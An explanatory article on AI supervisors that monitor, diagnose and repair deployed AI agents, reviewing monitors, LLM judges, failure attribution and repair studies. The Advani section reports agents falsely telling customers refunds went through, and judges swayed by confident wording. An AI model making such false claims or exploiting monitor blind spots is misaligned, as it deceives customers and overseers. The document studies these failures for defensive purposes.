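# AI supervisors that repair other AI systems: how a fix is validated before it goes live

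## What is an AI supervisor that repairs other AI systems?

An AI supervisor is an automated system that monitors another AI system in service, diagnoses its failures and changes it to stop them. The monitored system, called the supervised system, consists of a language model, its written instructions, the tools it can call, its memory and the data sources it reads. The fault can lie in any of these. Most supervised systems are AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over several steps and calls outside tools, such as a customer database or a payment service. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the request to the final result.

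An invented example makes the idea concrete. A retailer's refund assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, and 2% of them end in a wrong refund: the assistant pays money that the shop does not owe, or refuses money that it does. That makes 200 wrong outcomes a day. A dashboard would plot the 200 on a chart and leave the rest to an engineer. A filter would check each payment against a rule and block the ones that break it, which protects the shop's money but leaves the assistant as it was, ready to make the same mistake tomorrow. A supervisor goes further. Its monitor, the part that scores behaviour and raises alarms, picks out the bad conversations. Its diagnosis, a claim about which step or component caused the failure, is that the assistant takes the customer's word for the delivery date and never looks at the order record. The supervisor then proposes a repair, in this case one new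 sentence in the assistant's instructions: look up the delivery date before deciding. (Supervisors can change much else, from a single run to the model itself.)

The new sentence applies to all 10,000 conversations, including the 9,800 that were going well. A customer whose order came in two parcels, the second a week late, might now lose a refund because the record shows only the first delivery date. Suppose the repair fixes half of the 200 failures but breaks 1% of the 9,800 successes. The shop then has 100 old failures and 98 new ones, a total of 198, which is almost as many as before. Whether a repair is worth making depends on how many failures it fixes and how many successes it breaks, and the complaints that prompted it help estimate only the first.

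Research on repairing AI systems is easily confused with a larger, older body of work that has a similar name. The survey *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses "AgentOps" for the maintenance of agent systems and "AgenticOps" for the use of agents to maintain traditional systems, such as cloud services. It describes research on maintaining agents as sparse. Many of the tested methods for automated repair therefore come from ordinary software, where program code largely determines the behaviour and a failure often leaves an error in a log. Agents can fail without leaving an error. A coding agent may finish a program that still contains bugs, even though every step seemed to go well. The refund assistant's mistakes are similar, since a wrong payment goes through as smoothly as a right one. Results from cloud operations may well apply to AI agents, but anyone who uses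 them that way has to justify it.

### Guardian agents

The commercial name for these products is "guardian agents", a term from the consultancy Gartner. Gartner (2025) defines them as AI-based technologies that support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI, and describes three uses. Reviewers check AI output for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what agents do so that a person or another AI can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the agent is running.

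The term "guardian agent" is broad, and most of the systems it covers don't repair anything. A reviewer or a blocking protector is a filter, and a monitor is close to a dashboard. Only a protector that adjusts something lasting, such as the agent's permissions, changes the supervised system as a repair does. A company that buys a guardian agent may therefore still not have a supervisor like the one in the refund example.

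In June 2025, Gartner predicted that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of agentic AI markets by 2030. According to IT Brew, a trade publication, Gartner now puts current spending at under 1% of companies' agentic AI budgets and expects 5 to 7% by 2028. The two forecasts do not form a trend because the first is a share of a market and the second is a share of budgets. Gartner also sells advice on the subject, and its 2025 announcement does not explain how it reached its prediction. In a webinar poll of 147 technology executives included in that announcement, 24% had deployed a few AI agents and another 4% had deployed more than a dozen, so most of the predicted market did not yet exist. Gartner (2026) puts the market for securing AI at almost $4.8 billion in 2027, but that category is broader and the figure is of little use for estimating spending on repair.

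Gartner analysts warn in a market guide, quoted by IT Brew, that without independent safeguards "supervisory agents could inadvertently introduce new errors". They recommend monitoring the guardian agents themselves in real time and keeping timestamped logs that nobody can alter.

### The loop, and where testing enters it

The standard design for a supervisor is older than language models. Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, introduced "autonomic computing" in a speech in March 2001, naming it after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat without conscious effort. IBM was concerned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. In 2003 it published a blueprint that used structured control loops to monitor, analyse and react to changes.

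The loop itself appears in Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. An "autonomic manager" looks after a "managed element", which could be anything from a printer to a whole business. The manager works in four steps around a shared store of knowledge, and engineers abbreviate the arrangement to MAPE-K. For the refund assistant the steps would run as follows:

1. Monitor: collect conversations, payments and complaints, and flag the refunds that look wrong.
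2. Analyse: compare the flagged conversations and find the likely cause, here the unchecked delivery date.
3. Plan: choose a repair and write it out, here the new sentence in the instructions.
4. Execute: put the new instructions into the live assistant.

All four steps use the shared knowledge, which includes the refund policy, the current instructions, records of past runs and the history of earlier repairs. After the fourth step, the loop starts again with the monitor observing the changed assistant.

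None of the four steps is a test. Kephart and Chess did consider testing, but in their main illustration it happens after the change is installed. An accounting system installs an upgrade of five software modules. The upgrade is live for minutes before automated regression tests find faulty output in three of the modules and the system goes back to its old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and a map of module dependencies to trace the fault to one of the three, and sends a report to a human developer.

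They tested so late because they thought it would be "virtually impossible" to build test systems that capture the size and complexity of real ones. They suggested trying new components in place, alongside older, trusted ones that do the same job. King (2009), in *A self-testing approach for autonomic software*, pointed out that IBM's blueprint contained no workflow for testing at runtime, and built self-testing into three autonomic applications. *A self-testing autonomic container* proposes running the tests on copies of the managed resources, an early form of what is now called a digital twin. King, Allen and colleagues (2011), in *Safe Runtime Validation of Behavioral Adaptations in Autonomic Software*, extended runtime tests from single components to the whole system, ordering them by the dependencies between parts, and tried the method on a communication platform. Few researchers pursued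 runtime testing. *A Comparative case study on the engineering of self-testable autonomic software* cites a survey that found testing and assurance to be among the most neglected areas of the field.

Some fixes have to go live before there is time to test them. *Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) covers machines that act in the physical world, using the example of a hospital robot that escorts patients and carries equipment. The managing system has to adjust the robot's speed and distances within moments, so it uses a fast, approximate model to predict whether an adjustment will work. That model can be wrong. For example, it may predict that a new speed will work when the battery is too low to finish the job, which would leave a patient unattended. The paper proposes checking each adjustment afterwards, in the background, against a slower and more accurate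 reference such as a detailed simulator, and retraining the fast model wherever the two disagree. This improves later decisions, but the adjustment being checked has already taken effect.

Validation can therefore happen between planning and execution, during execution on a small part of the live system, or after execution. The choice depends mostly on how long the system can tolerate the fault. A robot with a failing battery can wait only seconds. The refund assistant loses money every hour, but a change to its instructions can wait an hour or a day for a test, and the loss is probably small compared with the risk to 9,800 good outcomes. Most repairs to an AI agent's instructions are more like the refund case, which is a reason to test before the fourth step rather than rely on recovery afterwards.

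Several terms describe this kind of test and release. A digital twin is a working copy or simulation of the live system on which the supervisor can try a repair without affecting users. The refund assistant's twin would have a copy of the order records and a payment tool that moves no money. Replay means rerunning recorded inputs, such as last week's conversations, with and without the repair and comparing the results. A regression is a case that the system handled correctly before the repair but handles wrongly after it, like the customer with two parcels. In a canary release, the operator first applies the change to a small share of live traffic, perhaps one conversation in a hundred, and compares it with the rest. Rollback returns the system to an earlier recorded state, here the instructions without the new sentence. A change's blast radius is how much of the surrounding system it could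 damage. Adding a sentence about delivery dates has a smaller blast radius than switching to a new language model.

### A real case: NVIDIA's internal assistant

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA applied the loop to NVInfo AI, an assistant that answers employees' questions about topics such as holidays, benefits and company policy. More than 30,000 employees can use the assistant, and about 800 of them ask it some 2,000 questions in a given week. A language model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised components. If a question needs a document search, the assistant rewrites it as search phrases, retrieves and ranks documents, and writes an answer with links to its sources.

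Monitoring was largely automatic. Software logged each question, the component the router chose, the rewritten query and the response time, and employees could press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In three months they gave 729 positive and 495 negative ratings. At 2,000 questions a week, that is about one rating for every twenty questions, and Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that such a small sample may be unrepresentative.

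Analysis took far more human work. One employee had asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, and the router had sent the question to the component for public holidays when it belonged with company policies. To find more errors of this kind, the team had a language model judge whether past routings were correct. It flagged 140 as wrong, of which 32 truly were. Shukla and colleagues credit the judge with detecting routing errors at a rate of 77%, but 32 out of 140 is 23%, and 77% is the share of false alarms. For errors in the rewriting step there was no automatic detector at all. In one such case the assistant had expanded "RESS", the company's Real Estate & Site Services, into "Resource Planning". People read 250 of the 495 complaints by hand and found ten errors of this type. (The reported rate is 3.2%, although ten in 250 is 4%.)

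The team planned to fine-tune two models, which means training them further on examples of the right behaviour. For the router, the team combined 729 original samples with the 32 corrections, removed duplicates, and kept 40% of the remaining 685 for testing. For the rewriting step, they picked four of the ten errors and had a large language model generate 5,000 artificial training examples from them.

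| Component | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 96% | 96% | 0.26 s | 0.08 s |
| Query rewriting | 73.8% | 77.5% | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

Both new models have 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) where the old ones had 70 billion, which accounts for the speed. They are less impressive as repairs. The rewriting gain of 3.7 percentage points was measured on artificial questions, not employees' own. The router became cheaper and faster, but its accuracy stayed at 96%. It now handles the Canadian vacation question correctly, but if it fixed some of the old errors in the test set, it must have broken about as many cases that used to work. Shukla and colleagues report the two totals but not the individual questions on which the routers differ, so readers can't count the regressions.

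The loop also repaired only routing and rewriting errors, which the team could identify and train away. Together, these errors accounted for about 8.5% of the complaints. Shukla and colleagues conclude that the searching, ranking and answer-writing stages need further work.

There is even less evidence about the release. NVIDIA keeps a regression set of about 300 questions with known correct answers. The original assistant scored 4.2 out of 5 for correctness on this set, but the results include no score for the repaired one. The team describes its deployment as progressive and recommends canary releases and defined rollback procedures, but it does not report how many complaints came in afterwards.

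NVInfo AI is a real instance of the loop, but its supervisor was partly a group of employees. Software did the logging, made the first pass over the routings, generated artificial examples and ran the training. People supplied the ratings, read the complaints, corrected the labels, chose which faults to repair and how, and coordinated the release. Shukla and colleagues call the manual analysis a major bottleneck, and their main goal for future work is software that can trace an error to the stage that caused it.

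## How does the supervisor find out what went wrong?

A supervisor has to find the runs that failed and work out why before it can repair anything. An agent can fail without logging an error, so the monitor needs other ways to find failed runs.

Three kinds of monitor can catch some of these failures: statistical alarms, language models that act as judges, and fixed checks that recompute parts of the answer. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares all three using 2,823 agent runs. Most of the agents ran on small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Dubey planted many of the failures, so the exact rates may not hold for a large commercial agent.

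### Statistical alarms

A statistical alarm learns what healthy runs look like and goes off when a run departs from them. It needs no examples of failure. In Dubey's version, a small network predicts the measurements for each step from the steps before it. The measurements cover the text the agent produced, how certain the model was of its words, and the action it took, including errors and delays. The gap between the predicted and actual measurements is the step's "surprise".

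Healthy runs contain surprising steps too, so one of them means little. A series of mild surprises is more worrying. The alarm adds them up with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ), with S₀ = 0

zₜ is the surprise at step t, scaled so that an ordinary healthy step scores around zero. κ is a fixed allowance subtracted at every step, and Sₜ is the running total. In a healthy run the allowance is usually larger than the surprise, which pushes the total down. The total can't fall below zero, so a long stretch of unsurprising steps can't mask later trouble.

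Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm goes off above 4. A single step with a surprise of 1.5 lifts the total to 1, and two ordinary steps bring it back to zero. Five steps in a row with a surprise of 1.5 lift it to 5 and trigger the alarm. Dubey keeps separate totals for text, certainty and actions, because averaging them could hide a problem in one, and sets the threshold using held-back healthy runs. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, about 95% of those runs never reach the threshold.

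The calculation takes less than a thousandth of a second per step, so it is fast enough to run on every conversation. Across nine sets of runs, the alarm caught between 48% and 100% of cases in which an agent got stuck in a loop, but at most 20% of those in which the agent worked from a wrong document. A loop changes the course of a run, but a run based on a wrong document may look normal, and the refund assistant's mistake is probably of this second kind.

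The alarm also needs time for the total to build. Dubey tried it on AFTraj-2K, a set of runs collected by another team, where 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging runs at random would catch.

A bigger problem for a supervisor is that the alarm doesn't carry over from one system to another. Dubey trained it on runs of one small model (Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters) and applied it to another (Llama 3.1, 8 billion) doing the same tasks with the same tools. It scored 0.527 on AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. It also raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Retraining it on the second model's healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

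Dubey concludes that the healthy runs must come from the exact configuration in service, including its tools and settings. A repair that replaces the model or adds a tool changes that configuration, so the supervisor's alarm may be out of date just when someone needs it to tell whether the repair worked.

### A second language model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads the record of a run and gives a verdict. It can also read the refund policy, so in principle it could catch the assistant's mistake on the first day. Dubey had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 161 labelled cases. It caught 54.8% of the failures and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the healthy cases. It flagged all 21 runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted data. The statistical alarm caught every corrupted-data failure in the same set of runs, so it could be useful to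 combine the two.

Judges have particular trouble detecting when an agent falsely claims to have done something. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. In some, the agent told a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. Such claims accounted for nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks. Advani tried five judge models with several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 (again on the AUROC scale), even with the full task specification. The judges were more likely to rule a run a success if the agent closed with confident words. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies in labelled runs reached 0.83. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer, stronger models may do better. False claims made up only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks,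 where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though other differences between the tasks may have contributed to the lower rate.

A judge can also notice a fault without affecting the result. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their own company's food and drink ordering agent using generated test conversations. The automated quality gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found in one batch, and none of the 23 defects they found in another. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order, and 113 of those were filed under "brand voice" because the scoring form offered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The scores also had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation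 only if the agent hung or broke a hard-coded rule. Much of this could be fixed by adding a category for such bugs to the form and connecting the judge's scores to the gate, and a supervisor that relies on a judge needs both.

### Checks that recompute the answer

A deterministic check is ordinary program code that compares what the agent did or claimed with the tool results it received. Dubey wrote three of them:

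- The first recalculates the agent's stated total from the figures its tools returned.
- The second confirms that the agent made every tool call that the task requires.
- The third tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can actually produce.

Dubey compared the checks with the statistical alarm on the same runs. Recalculating totals caught 60% of the failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The alarm caught 54%, with 11 false alarms in the same 63 runs. Adding the check for required calls raised the share caught to 96%.

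Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in that same set, so a later batch of 120 runs, with the checks unchanged, is a fairer test. Recalculating totals caught 54% of the failures in that batch, and adding the check for required calls increased this to 93%. The checks again raised no false alarms, this time in 64 healthy runs. On the same tasks with Llama 3.1, they caught all 110 failures. The checks' main advantage over the alarm is therefore that they raise fewer false alarms, and they also work on another model without retraining.

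For the refund assistant, one check could compare the promised refund with the payment tool's response, and another could require the assistant to read the order record before any payment. But whoever writes the second check must know that the lookup matters, so they have already made the diagnosis. Checks therefore suit failures that people can foresee. They can't detect a wrong but plausible value, such as an incorrect delivery date in the order record, unless they have another source to compare it with.

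### What rare failures do to the alarms

At the rates Dubey measured, the judge would flag about 110 of the refund assistant's 200 daily failures (54.8%) and about 510 of its 9,800 healthy conversations (5.2%). About 18% of those 620 flags would be real failures, so most repairs would start from a false alarm. The judge would miss the other 90 failures each day.

These rates are uncertain because Dubey's sample was small. The 95% confidence intervals are 44% to 65% for failures caught and 2% to 13% for false alarms. If the judge caught 65% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy conversations, it would flag 130 failures and 196 healthy conversations, so most flags would still be false alarms. With rates of 44% and 13%, it would flag 88 failures and 1,274 healthy conversations. Most of the flags from NVIDIA's routing judge were also false alarms.

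A high catch rate doesn't show that a judge can detect faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk and had a 14-billion-parameter model judge each run from only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge read the same text as in the fault-free versions. For these four kinds, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, and it flagged the fault-free versions just as often. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the matching fault-free runs from the catch rate, which gives zero here. The same subtraction with Dubey's figures gives about 50 percentage points, so Dubey's judge does detect failures, but there are too few failures for its flags to be reliable.

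The deterministic checks look much better. They raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.7% at 95% confidence, or around 460 false alarms a day across 9,800 healthy conversations. The check on the form of tool results has stronger support, with no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. By the same calculation, it would raise at most about 16 a day.

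A person reviewing flagged conversations loses a few minutes to each false alarm. A supervisor that acted on every flag would write hundreds of repairs a day for conversations that had gone well, and some of these might teach the assistant to refuse refunds that the shop owes. The supervisor can reduce this danger by waiting until many flagged conversations show the same symptom. That works against scattered errors, but not if the judge consistently misjudges one kind of conversation, such as those about orders sent in two parcels.

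### Tracing a failure to its cause

When a run has failed, the supervisor has to find the cause, a task researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave the task its standard definition. The "decisive error" is the earliest mistake whose correction, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success.

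The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. With GPT-4o as the investigator, the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at identifying the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with an average of about 12% for random guessing.

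Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on the same benchmark, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then follows those links forwards and backwards from suspicious steps. In one case, an agent correctly retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked one film while comparing two lists, and a later step reported the wrong count. Following the links led to the comparison, where the error began. DeFA's best results came with the model GLM-5.2.

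| Source | Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, average over short and long runs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short runs (9 steps on average) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long runs (29 steps on average) | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

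Much of the jump in the last row comes from an easier test. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so each failure has a single known cause. Even the plainest method, which gives the model the whole record and asks for the faulty step, gets 69.7% on Who&When Pro with GLM-5.2, against 17.9% on the original benchmark. Failures in service seldom have a single, clear cause, so the original is probably the better guide, and on it the best methods still misidentify the faulty step about half the time.

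Part of the shortfall may come from how models answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier identified the right step in 47.6% of short runs, while asking the same model directly identified it in at most 14.3%. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually lacks.

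Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of its cases and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several approaches, each with its own possible errors. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step (some cases had more than one problem). GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. Scores on the benchmark therefore understate how well models do when there is a definite answer, but a supervisor also has to deal with cases that don't have one.

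The cause of a failure can be hard to see because it may come well before the failure itself. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also develops a repair method, examines 83 failed runs of an agent handling simulated banking requests. The benchmark lists the actions each task requires, so the researchers could identify the earliest one that the agent got wrong or left out. Five runs had only communication errors. In the other 78, the first such error came a median of four required steps before the final failure, and in one case 26 steps before it. On average, 3.2 further errors followed it. Someone who starts from the end of the record, or from the part with the most errors, will therefore tend to mistake a consequence for the cause.

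One customer wanted to deposit a $25 cheque and then close an account. The agent left the amount out of the deposit request, so the deposit failed and the account could not be closed. When it was asked to correct itself, the agent attributed the failure to the account information and sent the same incomplete request again.

AgentTether's own method follows dependencies between steps, much like DeFA. It marks a suspicious region of the run, which contained the first wrong action in 56 of the 78 cases. However, its best single guess was off by a median of 5.5 steps, only slightly better than the 6.0 from blaming the most recent steps. The method narrows the search, but a repair based on that guess would often target the wrong step.

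Evidence from commercial use is similar, though it comes from a vendor. mabl, a company that sells automated software testing, uses an AI reviewer to read the sessions of its test-writing agent. The reviewer sees only the record of each session, not the program code. By mabl's own figures, the reviewer's descriptions of what went wrong are almost always accurate, and its explanations of why are right about 75 to 80% of the time. mabl does not explain in its account how it measured this.

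In one session, the reviewer reported that the agent kept trying to delete a step and that the server was failing to delete it. A repair based on that report would have changed how the agent retries failed requests. A second AI system, with access to the code, found that the deletion had worked, but another part of the software had put the step back four messages later. mabl's pipeline now groups failures by symptom and writes a fix only after this second system has confirmed the cause in the code. People still decide whether to merge the fix.

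Reading the code answered that question, but no faulty line of code caused the refund assistant's mistake. Checking a diagnosis of such a system means changing the suspected cause and running the system again.

### Testing the diagnosis

*DoVer* does this automatically. It keeps everything in a failed run before the suspected step, changes the instruction at that step and lets the agents continue from there, repeating this three times. If at least two of the three runs succeed, the diagnosis counts as validated. If the agents follow the new instruction in at least two runs and still make little or no progress, the diagnosis counts as refuted.

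Ma and colleagues report 234 such tests on web research and general assistant tasks. The tests validated 49 diagnoses, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123, more than half, were inconclusive, often because the agents could not or did not carry out the new instruction. One refuted diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file, when it already had the file open. Without a test, the supervisor would have put an instruction to open the file into service. In the test, the agent followed that instruction and the run failed again.

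Ma and colleagues found that different changes, made at different points, could each rescue the same failed run. A supervisor therefore doesn't need to find a single true cause, as long as its diagnosis leads to a change that works. The fault may also lie outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a broken test, a missing permission or an outdated dependency can make a correct action look defective, and that asking several automated readers does not by itself make the attribution reliable. It recommends recording the case as unresolved if the evidence cannot separate the plausible causes. For a supervisor, that would mean leaving the assistant as it is.

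To test the diagnosis that the refund assistant never looks at the order record, the supervisor can rerun the failed conversations from just before the decision, with the recorded delivery date included. If the assistant now decides correctly, that supports the diagnosis. If it still pays refunds that the shop doesn't owe, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in how it applies the policy. The test would be inconclusive if the recorded date were missing or wrong.

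The supervisor should also rerun the same conversations without the date, because a language model's output varies from run to run and some failures disappear by chance. In Dubey's repair experiments, 16% of the failed runs succeeded after a plain retry from an earlier step. If 16% of the refund conversations succeed without the date and 20% succeed with it, the missing lookup explains very few of the failures.

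## What can the supervisor change, and how well do the repairs work?

Once it has a diagnosis, the supervisor must choose what to change. The options differ mainly in how many other runs they affect. For the refund assistant, they range from retrying one conversation to retraining the language model.

| Repair | What it affects beyond the failing case | How easy it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun from a checkpoint, a saved point partway through the run | Nothing, unless the agent has acted on the outside world | Easy to discard, but a payment stays paid |
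| Guidance added to one run | Nothing once that run ends, with the same exception | As above |
| Changed instructions or tools | Every later run, and any other agent that shares the tool | Easy to restore the old text or code, but decisions made in the meantime stand |
| Changed memory or data sources | Every later run that reads the entry, and any other system that reads it | Possible if someone kept the old entry, but copies of the new one may have spread |
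| Switch to another model version | Every step of every run, and any alarm trained on the old model | Easy while the old version is still available |
| Changed model weights (its parameters) | Every step of every run, in ways that are hard to predict from the change | Easy for anyone who kept the old weights, but hard to remove one change among many |

A repair that affects more of the system can be easier to undo than a narrow one. A company can quickly reload a saved set of weights, but it may never recover a refund paid by mistake in a single rerun. However, changing the weights can cause errors in conversations unrelated to refunds, where nobody is looking for them. Changing shared data carries a similar risk. If the supervisor corrects a delivery date in the order record, the correction helps the refund assistant but also reaches the warehouse and the accounts department.

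Most of the experiments test either repairs to a single run or changes to weights. There is much less evidence about lasting changes to an agent's instructions, tools or memory, although these are often the obvious repairs for a company that rents its model.

### Rerunning from a checkpoint

Dubey tested repairs on a batch of 120 runs, of which 52% had succeeded. The deterministic checks flagged 55 runs, all of which had failed. Dubey rolled each one back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then let the agent continue with fresh calls to the model. Every version of the repair started from that step and differed only in the message to the agent.

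| Message to the agent after the rollback | Runs recovered | p-value against a plain rerun | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain rerun) | 16% | – | 14.7 |
| Which check had failed, without values | 45% | 0.0005 | 6.4 |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 0.035 | 5.8 |
| The finding, with its values | 36% | 0.019 | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 | 7.2 |
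| An adaptive policy | 21% | 0.61 | 10.6 |

The plain rerun, which Dubey calls the resampling control, is essential because some failed runs succeed on a second attempt whatever the message says. About 25 of the 55 runs recovered when the message named the failed check, but about nine would have recovered anyway, so naming the check accounts for roughly 16. More than a quarter of the runs recovered after the calculator instruction, but comparison with the control makes that result hard to distinguish from luck.

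The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the message made no difference. Researchers often accept a result below 0.05, but Dubey compared five messages with the same control. If all five were useless and the tests were independent, at least one result would still fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 here. Only the message naming the failed check meets that threshold. The general instruction and the detailed finding may well help, but 55 runs are too few to establish it.

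The detailed finding contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, but agents that received it recovered no more runs than agents given only the name of the check. Being given the answer therefore doesn't by itself explain the agents' successes. Dubey reports no test of the gap between 45% and 36%, so these results don't establish that agents do better with less information.

Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. The checks flagged no correct runs, so the repair was never tried on one and could not have broken any. A monitor with more false alarms would send correct runs back for another attempt, and some of those might come out wrong.

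Dubey also planted five kinds of fault in 25 live runs. A retry fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but none of the runs with other faults. If a tool is broken, a retry gets the same broken result. Agents stuck in a loop still benefited, because they stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

If the refund assistant's order lookup returns wrong dates, rerunning the conversation can't help, and the supervisor has to repair the tool or the data. Even a successful rerun fixes only that conversation.

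### Keeping guidance in force

Dubey's agents received their message close to the end of the task. AgentTether, which Zhao and colleagues developed, gives an agent guidance at the start of a new attempt and then tries to keep that guidance in effect for the whole run. They tested it on simulated customer service in retail, air travel and banking, with an agent running on the model Qwen3.7-max. The agent failed 123 of 261 tasks on the first attempt, and 83 of those failures were in banking.

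AgentTether builds its guidance in four steps:

1. Two detectors mark the suspicious part of the failed run. One learned what normal work looks like from 21,143 successful runs, mostly coding and command-line tasks. The other looks for steps that stand out from the rest of the same run.
2. A different language model reads the marked part, together with evidence about the failed outcome. It names a cause, the step where the run went off course and some hints for recovery.
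3. AgentTether condenses these into short instructions and places them at the start of the next attempt. They are deliberately general. For instance, they may tell the agent to use an account that is eligible for savings, but not which account that is.
4. A "repair memory" records which problems the latest attempt fixed and which remain, so that a later attempt doesn't undo an earlier fix. The agent gets up to three new attempts.

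Agents tend to stop following instructions they are given only once. Zhao and colleagues examined 173 new attempts in which the agent received instructions only at the start, and recorded the first step at which it broke one. Just after receiving the instructions, 99% of runs were following them. That share dropped to 71% by step 5 and fell below 50% at step 13. In banking, where tasks are long and have many rules, it fell below 50% at step 8.

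The curve probably somewhat overstates the problem. Once an agent broke one instruction, its run counted as non-adherent from then on, even if the agent immediately resumed following the guidance. AgentTether also often misidentified the faulty step, so some of the instructions may have been wrong, and ignoring a wrong instruction does no harm.

To counter the decline, AgentTether can supervise the new attempt as it happens. After a tool returns a result or the agent writes a reply, AgentTether checks for repeated calls, drift from the task, unexpected actions and corrections the agent hasn't yet made. If it finds a problem, it adds a reminder to the tool result or inserts a message. Limits on how often it can intervene are meant to keep it from overwhelming the agent.

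| Method, with up to three new attempts | Banking failures repaired (of 83) | All failures repaired (of 123) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry, with no feedback | 26.5% | 43.1% |
| Feedback on the outcome | 20.5% | 39.0% |
| The agent's own reflection on its failure | 26.5% | 44.7% |
| AgentTether, opening guidance only | 47.0% | 60.2% |
| AgentTether with supervision | 59.0% | 69.1% |

In banking, AgentTether repaired 49 failures and blind retry (retrying without any feedback) repaired 22, a gain of 32.5 percentage points. AgentTether also used about 13% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). With GPT-5.4 as the agent, it repaired 56 of 86 banking failures, compared with about 15 for blind retry. In retail, AgentTether repaired 25 of 26 failures, but blind retry repaired 23, so AgentTether's repair rate alone would overstate its benefit.

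Feedback on the outcome did slightly worse than no feedback, and the agent's own reflection added almost nothing. A repair apparently needs some outside evidence about where the run went wrong. Even rough evidence helped. Without the detector trained on successful runs, AgentTether's repair rate in banking fell to 27.7%, about the same as blind retry.

The supervision during the run also caused some failures. In banking, 13 tasks succeeded only with it, while three succeeded only without it. AgentTether stepped in an average of 11 times in the tasks it helped and 29 times in the three it hurt. In those three, it kept issuing warnings around an action the task required, and the agent kept revising its plan instead of going ahead.

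### The success signal

Zhao and colleagues call AgentTether "oracle-free", meaning that it needs no ground-truth answers or tests. The agent and the diagnosis don't have access to the correct solution, but the repair loop depends on the benchmark's results. Repair begins only if the benchmark has marked the run as failed, the diagnosis uses the evidence of failure, and the attempts stop as soon as one succeeds.

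A live refund assistant has no such verdict. Its supervisor would have to rely on a monitor, and the judge in Dubey's tests would flag about 110 of the 200 daily failures along with about 510 healthy conversations. If the supervisor repaired 59% of the flagged failures, it would fix about 65 conversations a day, but it would also rerun the 510 healthy ones. If it spoiled more than about 13% of those, it would spoil more conversations than it fixed. AgentTether's results can't show how many it would spoil, because Zhao and colleagues repaired only failed runs.

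Knowing when to stop is just as valuable. With three attempts and a reliable verdict, one success is enough. Without a verdict, the supervisor has to guess which attempt to keep and may throw away the right one. Blind retry had the same advantage in these tests, so the supervisor's lead over blind retry is better evidence of how well the repairs work than the 59% itself. A simulated bank can also start every attempt with the original account balances, whereas a real bank has to deal with whatever the failed attempt already did.

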